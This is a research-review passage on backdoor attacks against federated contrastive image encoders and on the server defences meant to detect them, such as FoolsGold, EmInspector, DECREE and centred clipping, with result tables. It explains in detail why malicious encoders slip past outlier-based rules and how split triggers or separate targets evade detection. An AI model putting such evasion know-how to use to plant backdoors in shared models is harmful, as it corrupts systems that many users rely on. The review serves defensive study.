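RFLBAT uses principal component analysis to reduce the updates to the few dimensions along which they vary most, then groups them with k-means clustering. This should work if the difference between malicious and benign clients is one of the largest differences among the updates.

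If two of ten clients are malicious and their updates lie at distance $D$ from the benign mean, the attack adds a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times D^2 = 0.16D^2$ along the direction from the benign mean to the malicious updates. Any direction in which benign clients vary more than this ranks above the attack's direction. With non-IID data, the leading directions may separate clients with animals from clients with vehicles, and clustering would then find those groups instead of the attackers.

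FLARE compares embeddings instead of parameters. The server passes the same images through all uploaded encoders and measures how far apart the resulting sets of embeddings are, using the maximum mean discrepancy. For two sets $A$ and $B$ and a similarity function $k$, its square is

$$\overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

where the bars are averages over pairs. The discrepancy is zero when the two sets have the same distribution (for a suitable $k$). FLARE treats encoders with unusually distant embeddings as malicious.

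This is closer to what the attacker changes, but the clean-image term keeps malicious embeddings near the global encoder's on the only images the server has. A rule that removes the most distant embeddings is therefore more likely to remove a benign client with unusual data than a malicious one. (Looking for embeddings that are too similar works much better.)

### Seven rules in one comparison

Qian and colleagues tested all of these rules except basic clipping. They also tested FoolsGold, which penalises clients that send similar updates. Five of the 25 clients were malicious, and the CIFAR clients had non-IID data. The table gives success rates for a shared trigger, except in the last column.

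| Rule | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, STL-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Success, CIFAR-100, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 69.37% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 92.08% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.10% | 99.47% | 99.31% | 97.68% | 86.79% |
| FLTrust | 70.57% | 99.51% | 99.83% | 99.33% | 99.79% |
| FoolsGold | 69.96% | 100% | 100% | 86.63% | 73.10% |
| FLAME | 70.04% | 99.40% | 92.94% | 94.30% | 87.57% |
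| RFLBAT | 69.21% | 99.80% | 99.18% | 97.34% | 99.69% |
| FLARE | 69.44% | 100% | 99.81% | 100% | 99.83% |
| Plain averaging* | 70.35% | 96.89% | 99.53% | 75.25% | 67.92% |

*Slightly different attack, as explained below.

On CIFAR-10, all seven rules left the attack success rate between 99.4% and 100%. The rate was slightly lower under plain averaging, at 96.89%, but the tests differed. In the tests of defences, malicious clients spent the first of their ten training passes on ordinary training to simulate a stealthier attack, which they didn't do in the test of plain averaging. The three-point difference could easily come from this change or from chance.

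All seven rules did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-100, by 11 to 25 points with a shared trigger, and this gap is harder to dismiss. Its exact size is uncertain because success rates fluctuated from round to round. Running plain averaging against the same version of the attack would have settled the question.

The STL-10 results show that the rules can fail even when clients have IID data. Qian and colleagues gave each client a random sample of STL-10's unlabelled images in all their experiments, so those clients had IID data, yet attack success rates were still between 92.94% and 100%. Random augmentation and small samples may by themselves spread benign updates enough to hide the malicious ones, or the malicious updates may be so close to the centre that little spread is needed. No matching test of the seven rules exists for IID data from CIFAR-10, so it's unclear how much non-IID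 data contributes to the failure.

The server also trimmed only two values from each end, but about 30% of rounds would have had three or more malicious clients. Trimmed mean had no guarantee in those rounds, even under ideal conditions. This probably isn't the main reason it failed, because Krum did no better even though it allowed for three attackers, a limit that only about 6% of rounds would exceed.

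### Excluding benign clients

A defence can be worse than no defence because removing a benign client gives everyone else more weight. If $m$ of $K$ equal clients are malicious and a rule removes $e$ benign clients but no malicious ones, the malicious share rises to

$$q' = \frac{m}{K-e}$$

With two malicious clients out of ten, removing four benign clients raises the malicious share from a fifth to a third. In the toy model of how a backdoor accumulates, the backdoor then closes half of the remaining gap in about three and a half rounds instead of nearly six. A rule lowers the malicious share only if it removes a larger fraction of the malicious clients than of the benign ones.

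Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one client's update. If that client is malicious, its encoder becomes the new global encoder (for $\eta=1$). The attacker achieves model replacement without scaling its update, and no benign update in that round weakens the backdoor. This may explain why, on CIFAR-100, the attack with a shared trigger had a success rate of 99.97% under Krum and 75.25% under plain averaging.

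Excluding outliers also does harm when nobody is attacking. Outlier rules tend to remove clients with unusual data, whose images the other clients can't replace. A hospital with rare cases might therefore have little influence on the shared encoder, even though its updates are honest.

### The conflict over FoolsGold

FoolsGold is based on almost the opposite assumption to the other rules. Fung and colleagues designed it against sybils, multiple fake clients run by one attacker. They expected sybils to send updates more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differ. This assumption seems to suit contrastive backdoors with a shared target very well.

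The server adds up each client's past updates into a history $H_i=\sum_t\delta_i^t$, because single updates are noisy, and finds the client's greatest similarity to anyone else:

$$v_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(H_i,H_j)$$

The client's weight starts as $\alpha_i = 1-v_i$. A correction called pardoning reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. The server then divides all weights by the largest one and applies

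$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant, usually 1. Finally it cuts off the result at 0 and 1.

In supervised learning, FoolsGold kept the success rate of attacks by five sybils below 1% in Fung and colleagues' tests with different data distributions. It also stopped 990 sybils that attacked a digit classifier with ten honest clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found it much more resistant to sybils than FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The same paper points out its storage and computing demands. The server must store a history for each client and compare every pair, which means almost 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 clients. With ten million parameters at four bytes each, their histories would take up 40 gigabytes.

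Huang and colleagues' results fit the theory. FoolsGold kept the attack success rate low throughout training when the malicious clients shared their targets. When each client had its own target, their updates were less alike, and the success rate rose slowly at first but eventually became high. With scaled updates, the attack was again more effective against FoolsGold when the clients had separate targets.

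In Qian and colleagues' experiments, however, FoolsGold allowed a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 even though all malicious clients shared one target, one trigger and one reference image. The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 3 of 10 in every round | 5 of 25, about 2 of 10 per round |
| Participation of malicious clients | every round | random, about 40% of rounds |
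| Training passes, malicious | 10 | 10, the first one ordinary |
| Training passes, benign | 1 | 10 |
| Shared targets | 3 | 1 |
| Encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |

The number of training passes probably matters. Huang and colleagues' benign clients made only one pass, so their updates were likely short, noisy and unlike one another. The malicious clients trained for longer and took part in every round, so their common direction could build up in their histories. Both conditions make sybils easy to recognise.

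Qian and colleagues' benign clients made ten passes, which gave ordinary learning more chance to move them in a common direction. Some also had similar data. If the server's operator independently assigned each client two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, we would expect about four pairs among the 20 benign clients to share both classes. FoolsGold could mistake such pairs for sybils.

FoolsGold's last steps would then exaggerate the mistake. Suppose each benign client's greatest similarity to any other client is 0.95, and each malicious client's is 0.85. Ignoring pardoning, their initial weights are 0.05 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.33 and 1. The logarithmic formula turns these into 0 and 1, so FoolsGold would exclude all the benign clients and keep all the malicious ones. We don't know whether the similarities were in this order, but that would explain an attack success rate of 100%.

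The results across datasets are consistent with this explanation. Benign clients had the least overlap on CIFAR-100, where each held four of the 100 classes, and the attack's success rate against FoolsGold was lowest there, at 86.63%. But its success rate against plain averaging was also lowest on CIFAR-100, so the dataset may have been harder to attack.

The two groups may also have compared different parts of the network. Fung and colleagues measured similarity only in a classifier's output layer, where parameters relate directly to classes, and left the other layers for future work. A contrastive encoder has no such layer, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report which layers they compared instead. Qian and colleagues took their FoolsGold settings from an earlier paper on covert attacks in federated learning.

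Rerunning Huang and colleagues' experiment with ten passes for benign clients and random participation for malicious ones would test most of these explanations. For now, their result is evidence that FoolsGold can work against shared targets under favourable conditions, while Qian and colleagues' is evidence that it can fail completely under more ordinary ones.

FoolsGold can't be expected to help against a lone attacker, because it detects malicious clients by the similarity of their updates to one another. Fung and colleagues found that it performed worst in this situation and recommended combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. In a system of ten hospitals with one compromised member, the server would depend on Multi-Krum alone, which may remove an honest hospital instead of the compromised one.

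## Comparing the embeddings of uploaded encoders

Qian and colleagues designed EmInspector, a defence that reverses the usual search for outliers. The server passes a few clean images, called inspection images, through every uploaded encoder and drops the encoders whose embeddings are most similar to those of the other encoders. FLARE also compares embeddings but drops the least similar encoders. On CIFAR-10, where seven other rules left the attack success rate above 97%, EmInspector lowered it to 17.71% with a shared trigger and 13.28% with a split one. Before the attack, the clean encoder's rate was 13.03%.

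### Why malicious encoders agree

Two parts of the attacker's loss make malicious encoders produce similar embeddings for the same clean image. The clean-image term trains each malicious encoder to embed clean images as a clean encoder does, and in Qian and colleagues' attack all malicious clients use the same clean encoder, the global one from just before the attack began. The trigger term moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. Because triggered images consist mostly of ordinary content, the embeddings of some ordinary content move in the same direction. Benign clients have no such common objective, so their embeddings differ more.

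Qian and colleagues measured the side effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing images of the target class with images of the other classes, using 50 images per class. The target class was more similar to the others in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one. The difference grew early in backdoor training, then shrank to a stable level. They think the encoder initially relies on the ordinary content of triggered images and later learns to use the trigger.

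They also give a short proof. Let $\sigma_i$ be the similarity that malicious encoder $i$ gives to a clean image $x$ and the reference image. If two malicious encoders $i$ and $j$ give the reference image the same embedding, the angle between their embeddings of $x$ can't exceed the sum of the two angles to the reference image. In terms of similarities,

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)\ \ge\ \sigma_i\sigma_j-\sqrt{(1-\sigma_i^2)(1-\sigma_j^2)}$$

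Backdoor training raises $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, so the right-hand side rises too.

However, this is only a lower limit, and often a very loose one. If both similarities rise from 0.5 to 0.6, the limit rises from −0.5 to −0.28. Two encoders that started the round with the same parameters are probably far more similar than that, so the proof doesn't establish that their actual similarity increases. The proof also assumes that the malicious clients share a reference image, or at least that their reference images have nearly the same embedding.

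The clean-image term gives a tighter version of the argument, in which the clean encoder's embedding of $x$ replaces the reference image's embedding. If each malicious encoder's embedding of $x$ has a similarity of 0.98 to the clean one, the malicious embeddings have a similarity of at least $2\times0.98^2-1$, or about 0.92, to each other. This version works even without a common target, because it only requires malicious clients to stay close to the same clean encoder on clean images, which their loss already trains them to do.

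### The voting rule

For each inspection image $x$, the server adds up each encoder's similarities to all the others:

$$d_i(x)=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)$$

It then calculates the mean and median of these sums and uses the larger as a threshold. An encoder whose sum reaches the threshold gets one point, and any other encoder loses one. After the last image, the server drops every client with a positive score and averages the remaining uploads as usual. The scores reset to zero in the next round.

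Suppose a round has three benign and two malicious encoders. For one inspection image, the benign encoders have a similarity of 0.70 to one another, the malicious ones have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and a benign and a malicious encoder have a similarity of 0.75. The sums are

- 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.90 for each benign encoder;
- 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.20 for each malicious encoder.

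The mean is 3.02 and the median is 2.90, so the threshold is 3.02. Both malicious encoders gain a point and all three benign ones lose a point.

The malicious encoders stand out because they are closer to the benign encoders than the benign encoders are to one another. They don't need to be unusually similar to each other. If their similarity to each other were also 0.75, their sums would be 3.00 and the threshold 2.94, so they would still gain a point.

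A little algebra shows why. Let $u_i$ be the embedding $f_i(x)$ scaled to length 1. Then

$$d_i(x)=u_i^\top\Big(\sum_j u_j\Big)-1$$

so the encoder with the largest sum is the one whose embedding points most nearly in the average direction. EmInspector removes the most central uploads, whereas Krum looks for a central upload and keeps it. The formula also lets the server calculate the sums without comparing every pair of clients, so the cost of this step grows only in proportion to their number.

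An honest client can also be central, either because its data are typical or because it has trained very little and is still close to the encoder it received. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, all honest clients had the same number of images and trained for the same length of time, so the results don't measure how often EmInspector would drop honest clients with little data or slow devices.

### Detection and false alarms

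EmInspector did well on all three datasets. The next table gives attack success rates when 20% of the clients were malicious and the CIFAR clients had non-IID data.

| Dataset | Clean encoder | Best of the seven other rules, shared trigger | EmInspector, shared trigger | EmInspector, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.03% | 99.40% | 17.71% | 13.28% |
| STL-10 | 8.76% | 92.94% | 8.78% | 10.25% |
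| CIFAR-100 | 0.75% | 86.63% | 0.21% | 0.42% |

The 17.71% success rate is probably a little high by chance. When Qian and colleagues repeated that test with four other weightings of the attacker's loss, the rate was between 13.63% and 14.33%. With IID data it was 12.09% on CIFAR-10 and 0.94% on CIFAR-100. With other network types it was between 13.58% and 16.02%.

EmInspector found every malicious client at all the shares for which they report error rates. Its main cost is that it also drops benign clients. A client that reaches the threshold on $k$ of 100 inspection images has a score of $k-(100-k)$, so the average scores they report give the number of images on which a typical client reached the threshold:

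| Malicious share | Benign clients dropped | Images over the threshold, benign client | Images over the threshold, malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 47.4 | – |
| 10% | 20% | 44.5 | 73.2 |
| 20% | 5% | 39.7 | 77.1 |
| 30% | 2.83% | 37.4 | 70.6 |
| 40% | 0% | 30.0 | 72.9 |

The server drops a client that reaches the threshold on more than 50 images. The rule needs a vote over many images because benign clients reach the threshold surprisingly often on single images.

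The table also shows why false alarms are rarer when there are more attackers. Assuming ten clients per round in the stated proportions, about 4.7 of them reach the threshold on an average image in every row, with or without malicious clients, because the threshold is always near the middle of the sums. When four clients are malicious, they make up 2.9 of those 4.7, so only about 1.8 of the six benign clients reach the threshold. When none are malicious, all 4.7 are benign, and a third of the benign clients reach the threshold on more than 50 images.

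Most rounds in a real system presumably have no attacker, so the 35% rate matters most in practice. It would be 60% if the server used the mean alone as its threshold. Accuracy still fell only slightly. Without an attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.06% with plain averaging, 70.64% with EmInspector and 69.88% with the mean-only version. One reason may be that EmInspector drops the most typical clients, whose images the others can largely replace, whereas outlier rules drop the unusual ones.

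A server that roughly knows the share of malicious clients can reduce false alarms. With 10% malicious clients, Qian and colleagues tried counting only the encoders with the top 30% of sums on each image. The share of benign clients dropped fell from 20% to zero, and the server still found every malicious client. But a server rarely has a good estimate of the share of malicious clients, and it would lose the benefit if the estimate were wrong.

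The perfect detection rate may be based on fairly few rounds. At a malicious share of 20%, the published false-alarm rates for the five loss weightings are 1.25%, 5%, 5%, 8.75% and 7.5%. These are all multiples of 1/80, as ten rounds with eight benign clients each would produce. If so, EmInspector caught all of the roughly 100 malicious uploads across the five weightings. A detector that missed 3% of malicious uploads would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching them all.

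### Inspection images

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own clean data, so those data must resemble the clients' data. EmInspector only needs images that reveal the differences between encoders. Qian and colleagues normally used 100 unlabeled images chosen at random from the training set, but found that ten were enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 on STL-10. Since EmInspector needs so few images and no labels, a server could take them from the web or a public dataset.

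The images needn't show the same kinds of objects either. EmInspector still worked on CIFAR-10 encoders when the server used 100 pictures of traffic signs. This is plausible because encoders that stay close to a common clean one on photographs of animals and vehicles will probably also stay close to it on many other pictures.

When Qian and colleagues replaced the images with random numbers, EmInspector worked when 40% of clients were malicious but did poorly when fewer were, and it made more mistakes than with real images. An encoder's response to noise may be a poor guide to how it embeds photographs. The researchers suggest using random inputs only when the server has no clean images but can estimate the share of malicious clients.

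With ten clients and 100 images, the server computes 1,000 embeddings per round, which takes very little computation compared with the clients' training. But the server needs access to each uploaded encoder separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

### Which attackers the tests cover

EmInspector seems to detect even a lone attacker, which it couldn't do if similarity among malicious encoders were the only sign of an attack. Qian and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their test with 10% malicious clients probably includes it. In the version that counted the top 30% of sums, the reported scores imply that a malicious client was counted on 63.1% of images and a benign client on 26.3%. With one malicious and nine benign clients, the average number counted per image would be 0.631 + 9 × 0.263, or almost exactly three, which is 30% of ten. With two malicious clients,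 it would be 3.4. So it seems that each measured round had one malicious client and that EmInspector found it every time.

This result supports the explanation based on the clean-image term, because a lone malicious encoder has no other malicious encoder to resemble in that round but can still be more central than the benign ones. The result also makes EmInspector more promising than FoolsGold for a group of ten hospitals with one compromised member. However, the evidence comes from one experiment with one type of attack, and the server also dropped a fifth of the honest clients unless it was given the expected number of attackers.

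Qian and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to EmInspector. In one test, each malicious client used a different reference image, and in another, each used a different clean encoder for comparison. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates stayed between 13.91% and 15.52% in both tests, whether 20% or 30% of clients were malicious and whether triggers were shared or split. The rates were at most 9.01% on STL-10 and 0.61% on CIFAR-100.

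These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Qian and colleagues don't report how well the modified attacks worked without a defence. Changing the reference image can be enough to make an attack fail, as Jia and colleagues found with different photographs of trucks. Qian and colleagues report only accuracies and success rates for the modified attacks, not the detection rates that would have shown whether EmInspector stopped them.

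In a third test, attackers who knew that the server used cosine similarity trained with other loss functions. Their attacks failed even with no defence in place, reaching at most 18.57% on CIFAR-10. Qian and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need a new kind of loss, which could be difficult to design. But the test did not measure how well EmInspector detects such attacks, since none of them produced a working backdoor.

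None of the tests gave malicious clients different target classes. This gap matters because Huang and colleagues found that separate targets defeated FoolsGold, while a shared set of targets did not. With separate targets, Qian and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because the reference images no longer give the malicious clients anything in common. The clean-image term would still keep their encoders close to the same clean encoder, so EmInspector might well still work. Testing it on Huang and colleagues' attack would show whether it does.

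Qian and colleagues also report no test of EmInspector on data-level attacks. Clients in such an attack train with the ordinary contrastive loss, without a clean-image term, so there is little reason to expect their encoders to be unusually central. This matters less if averaging weakens those attacks enough, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't always do so.

In a 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 90% for a new attack even with EmInspector in place. They don't report how EmInspector performed against an older attack in the same system, so it's unclear how much of the failure was due to the new attack and how much to other differences, such as a different contrastive method and having only five clients, one of them malicious. Qian and colleagues designed EmInspector themselves, and nobody seems to have replicated their results independently. The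 safest reading is that EmInspector works very well against the three-term attack in the system where they tested it, but that a server can't rely on it against other attacks.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The server could use the contrastive loss to detect most model-level backdoors immediately if it could add the trigger to its own images. Some defences therefore try to reconstruct the trigger from the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, DECREE and Neural Cleanse, on every encoder uploaded in their federated system.

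DECREE works directly on an encoder and needs no labels. It looks for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding when it is present. In outline, it searches for a pattern $e$ that minimises

$$-\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x\oplus e),\,f(x'\oplus e)\big)}+\lambda\,|e|$$

where the bar is an average over pairs of images $x$ and $x'$, $|e|$ is the size of the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Almost any encoder will give two images the same embedding if the pattern covers both of them completely. If a small patch is enough, the encoder probably has a backdoor.

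Neural Cleanse was designed for supervised classifiers. For each class, it searches for a pattern that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. It then checks whether any class needs an unusually small pattern. To use it on an encoder, the server must first train a classifier on top, which requires labelled images and a guess about the downstream task. An attack that targets house number recognition might not be detectable in a classifier of animals and vehicles.

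Zhang and colleagues gave the server between 1% and 15% of the entire training set for these searches, and the server rejected any upload that looked backdoored. They describe the effect on their own attack, BADFSS, as limited. They attribute this to both defences relying on triggered images having very similar embeddings, a pattern that is less clear with BADFSS than with other attacks. Wang and colleagues later reported that both defences also failed against their new attack, but the two papers share an author, so this isn't independent confirmation.

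Neither result is much evidence about the three-term attack. Huang and colleagues found that the attack gave most triggered images almost the same embedding as the reference image, which is the pattern DECREE looks for. DECREE might therefore detect a malicious upload that BADFSS's inventors wouldn't have produced. Comparing DECREE and EmInspector on the same three-term attack would be useful because they depend on different signs of a backdoor.

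Unlike EmInspector, trigger reconstruction tests each encoder separately, so it doesn't depend on how much the benign clients differ or how many attackers there are. The server, or anyone who later downloads the encoder, could also run it on the finished global encoder.

But it needs much more data and computation. On CIFAR-10, 1% to 15% of the training set is 500 to 7,500 images, and in a real federated system those images would be on the clients' devices. Each upload also needs its own search, so ten uploads per round over 30 rounds would require 300 searches with DECREE. Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each class, or 43 per upload for traffic signs.

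### Other recent defences

Newer work on supervised federated learning also compares clients' internal representations, but doesn't always find the same pattern. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes each model by the distances between its representations of different inputs, then compares these descriptions across clients. In its examples with handwritten digits and Yahoo Answers questions, six benign models formed a dense group, while four malicious models were further away and more scattered, with both IID and non-IID data.

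EmInspector would probably drop the wrong clients in that system, because the benign models were the central ones. Labels may explain the difference. Benign clients with labels all learn the same answers, while a malicious client also learns wrong answers for triggered images, which makes its model differ from theirs. In contrastive learning, benign clients have no common answers to learn, and the malicious clients' loss keeps their encoders close to the global encoder. A server therefore needs to know how the clients train before it can treat either central or unusual clients as malicious.

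*Defending the Edge* (2025) argues that most defences measure only one aspect of a client's behaviour, which an attacker can optimise against. This criticism applies to EmInspector, which relies on a single similarity score. *Defending the Edge* proposes combining complementary measures so that an attacker can't satisfy all of them and keep the backdoor effective. Its server also holds a small dataset, and the defence remained effective when those data came from a different distribution than the clients' data, which agrees with EmInspector's result for traffic signs.

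Other methods protect self-supervised encoders without comparing clients. *DEFUSE* (2026) uses generative models to detect backdoored encoders. A server could try it on each upload or on the global encoder, but it would have to detect backdoors that averaging has weakened.

*DeDe* detects triggered images instead of backdoored encoders. It trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. If a triggered picture of a cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, the rebuilt picture should look quite different from the original. The owner of a downstream classifier could run this check on incoming images without access to any client's upload. However, it wouldn't keep the backdoor out of the shared encoder, and every classifier owner would have to run it separately.

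## What robust aggregation would need to change

A better aggregation rule would have to limit each client's total influence over training without excluding honest clients that have unusual data. The server would also have to test how the uploaded encoders behave, which is difficult if cryptography prevents it from seeing individual uploads. No existing rule meets all these requirements. Researchers have worked on them separately, mostly for supervised learning.

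### Memory across rounds

Krum, trimmed mean and EmInspector use only information from the current round. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that attackers can exploit every rule of this kind.

Suppose ten clients train an encoder with a single parameter, and in every round eight send an update of 0 and two send 5. If the same two malicious clients send the 5s every time, the correct update is 0. If instead all ten clients are honest, and a different two send 5 each round because their random batches contained unusual images, the correct update is the mean, 1. A server that ignores which client sent which number receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its aggregate update must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More rounds don't help, because the server receives the same ten numbers every round.

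The theorem makes this general. Let $q$ be the malicious share of the clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest client's gradient, and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For some training problems, any rule that ignores identities ends with a loss above the minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{q\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts.

A server with a memory could tell the two cases apart. If all ten clients are honest, each client's average over many rounds approaches 1. If two are malicious, their averages stay at 5 and the others' stay at 0. Karimireddy and colleagues get this effect by having each client send a running average of its gradients $g_i^t$, known as momentum:

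$$m_i^t = \beta\,m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_i^t$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients. Random variation mostly cancels out, but a push that a malicious client repeats in every round remains. The server then combines the averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big)$$

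Here $n$ is the number of clients and $\tau$ the largest distance that counts in full.

They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious (11 in one of the attacks). Momentum generally improved every rule tested, and centred clipping did best in almost all experiments. Under two attacks that spread small pushes over many rounds, centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers.

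These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results don't carry over directly to backdoors. The guarantee limits how far training ends from a minimum of the loss, but a backdoor hardly changes the loss. Many sets of encoder parameters can have nearly the same loss, and some of them contain a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate, open problem. The constants in their guarantee are also very loose. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, and at that share it allows an error of about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates.

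Limiting the size of each client's update in a round doesn't prevent small malicious shifts from adding up over many rounds. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and each update's norm is limited to $\tau = 1$, they can shift the average by up to 0.2 per round, or 6 over 30 rounds if every shift is in the same direction. The server could instead cap the sum of each client's contributions over all rounds, but this would also restrict honest clients whose data consistently move the model in an unusual direction.

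Memory also requires stable client identities. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every rule, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies attackers that switch identities and compares methods by how much history they depend on. A long memory can be a weakness against such attackers, because a client that has just turned malicious still has a record of honest updates.

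In a small group of hospitals, every client takes part in every round, so the server quickly builds up a record of each one. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, an average client uploaded about 12 times during a 30-round attack. A phone in a system of millions might upload only once, so the server would have no earlier uploads from it to compare with.

### Clients with different data

Even with memory, the server in the example can't tell whether the two clients that always send 5 are persistent attackers or honest clients with images that nobody else has. If they are honest, the correct update is 1, but the server receives exactly the same numbers in both cases.

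*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turns this argument into a second lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. In the worst case, any algorithm stops at a point where the squared length of the true gradient is at least of order $q\,\zeta^2$. More rounds, memory or computing power can't lower this error.

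The bound can be avoided if a single set of parameters is optimal for every honest client. Honest gradients then all shrink to zero, so a malicious update stands out towards the end of training. Very large supervised networks often come close to this condition because they can fit all the training data. It's less clear that contrastive encoders do. A client that has only images of cats and ships can lower its loss by spreading them over the whole embedding space, while the shared encoder must leave room for the other eight classes.

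Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a practical remedy. The server randomly sorts the updates into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This divides the squared distances between honest inputs by $s$. They tested it on handwritten digits with non-IID clients. One test had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the other, all the malicious clients copied one honest client, which gave its data too much weight. The table gives classification accuracy.

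| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | 20% malicious | 20% malicious, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

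Bucketing clearly helped the rules that look for a typical update. Without it, models trained with those rules learnt little beyond the two or three most common digits, even with no attackers. But no rule did noticeably better than plain averaging in these tests, and none of the attacks was a backdoor.

Bucketing lets one malicious client contaminate a whole bucket. With ten clients, two of them malicious, and buckets of two, the malicious clients land in different buckets eight times out of nine. Two of the five buckets are then contaminated, so the malicious share doubles from 20% to 40%. The guarantee for Krum requires this share to stay below 25%, which rules out bucketing when a fifth of the clients are malicious.

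Bucketing also doesn't prevent Krum from selecting malicious updates that are closer to the benign mean than the benign updates are. In the earlier model of nearly perpendicular updates, benign updates lie at distance $\rho$ from their mean and a malicious one lies at distance $D$. The squared distance from the mean is $\rho^2/2$ for the average of two benign updates and $(\rho^2+D^2)/4$ for the average of a benign and a malicious update, which is smaller whenever $D<\rho$. Krum would therefore tend to select a contaminated bucket, in which the malicious client has half the weight. That is better than Krum without buckets but worse than plain averaging, where both malicious clients together have a fifth of the weight.

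*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticises bucketing because an unlucky draw may put similar clients in the same bucket and barely reduce the differences between updates. It instead replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, which estimated the honest mean more accurately in its experiments. But malicious updates near the centre are among every update's nearest neighbours. With ten clients and two expected attackers, each average covers eight updates. If both malicious updates are always among the eight, they make up a quarter of each average, compared with a fifth of the original updates.

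Aggregation rules that favour typical updates harm honest clients with rare data. *Attack of the Tails* measured this with pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10. The attacker held some of these pictures, labelled "truck", and ten honest clients held others. Krum never selected an update from any of these eleven clients. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum blocked the backdoor but also excluded this client's updates, and the global model was poor at recognising WOW Airlines planes.

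### Testing for unknown triggers

The server can't tell from parameters alone whether an unusual client is honest, so it also has to examine how the client's encoder represents images, even though it doesn't know the trigger.

*Attack of the Tails* proves that detecting a backdoor without knowing the trigger is NP-hard in general. Suppose the server has a network $f$ and the correct function $g$. No known algorithm can determine in a reasonable time, in every case, whether some input makes them differ, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, so that finding an input on which $f$ and $g$ differ amounts to solving the puzzle.

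The paper also argues that searches guided by gradients can miss a backdoor completely. Consider a network that outputs

$$\max(0,\ \bar{x} - 0.75)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all pixel values, each between 0 and 1. For a small colour image with 3,072 random values, the chance that the average exceeds 0.75 is below $10^{-166}$. Everywhere else the output is exactly zero and so is its gradient, so the search gets no hint of where to look. (The paper's proof sketch sets the threshold at 0.5, which a random image exceeds half the time, so the argument needs a higher threshold like this one.)

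These results rule out a test that finds every possible backdoor in every possible network, but not one that finds most of the backdoors attackers actually use. A real trigger has to be practical to add to an image, and a trained encoder often responds to parts of it, so these partial responses can guide a search for the whole trigger. Qian and colleagues' split trigger is evidence that encoders respond to parts, because the assembled trigger worked although each malicious client had trained on only one piece. EmInspector looks for side effects on clean images instead of searching for the trigger. A server can therefore find good evidence of a backdoor, but it can't prove that an encoder has none.

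The search also has to cover the right kind of trigger. Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches, on classifiers built on backdoored contrastive encoders. It flags a backdoor when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The average score was 1.09 for patch triggers and 0.72 for triggers that changed the image's frequency content, which subtly alters the whole picture. In supervised models, the scores were 4.57 and 1.47, so even there Neural Cleanse reliably found only the patches.

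Benign clients could also help by training against unknown triggers. If they pasted random patches onto one view of each image, the contrastive loss would pull the patched view towards the unpatched one and train the encoder to ignore patches. Benign updates would then tend to remove the backdoor. In the toy model of how a backdoor accumulates, raising the benign pull from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the backdoor's steady-state strength from 0.86 to 0.56.

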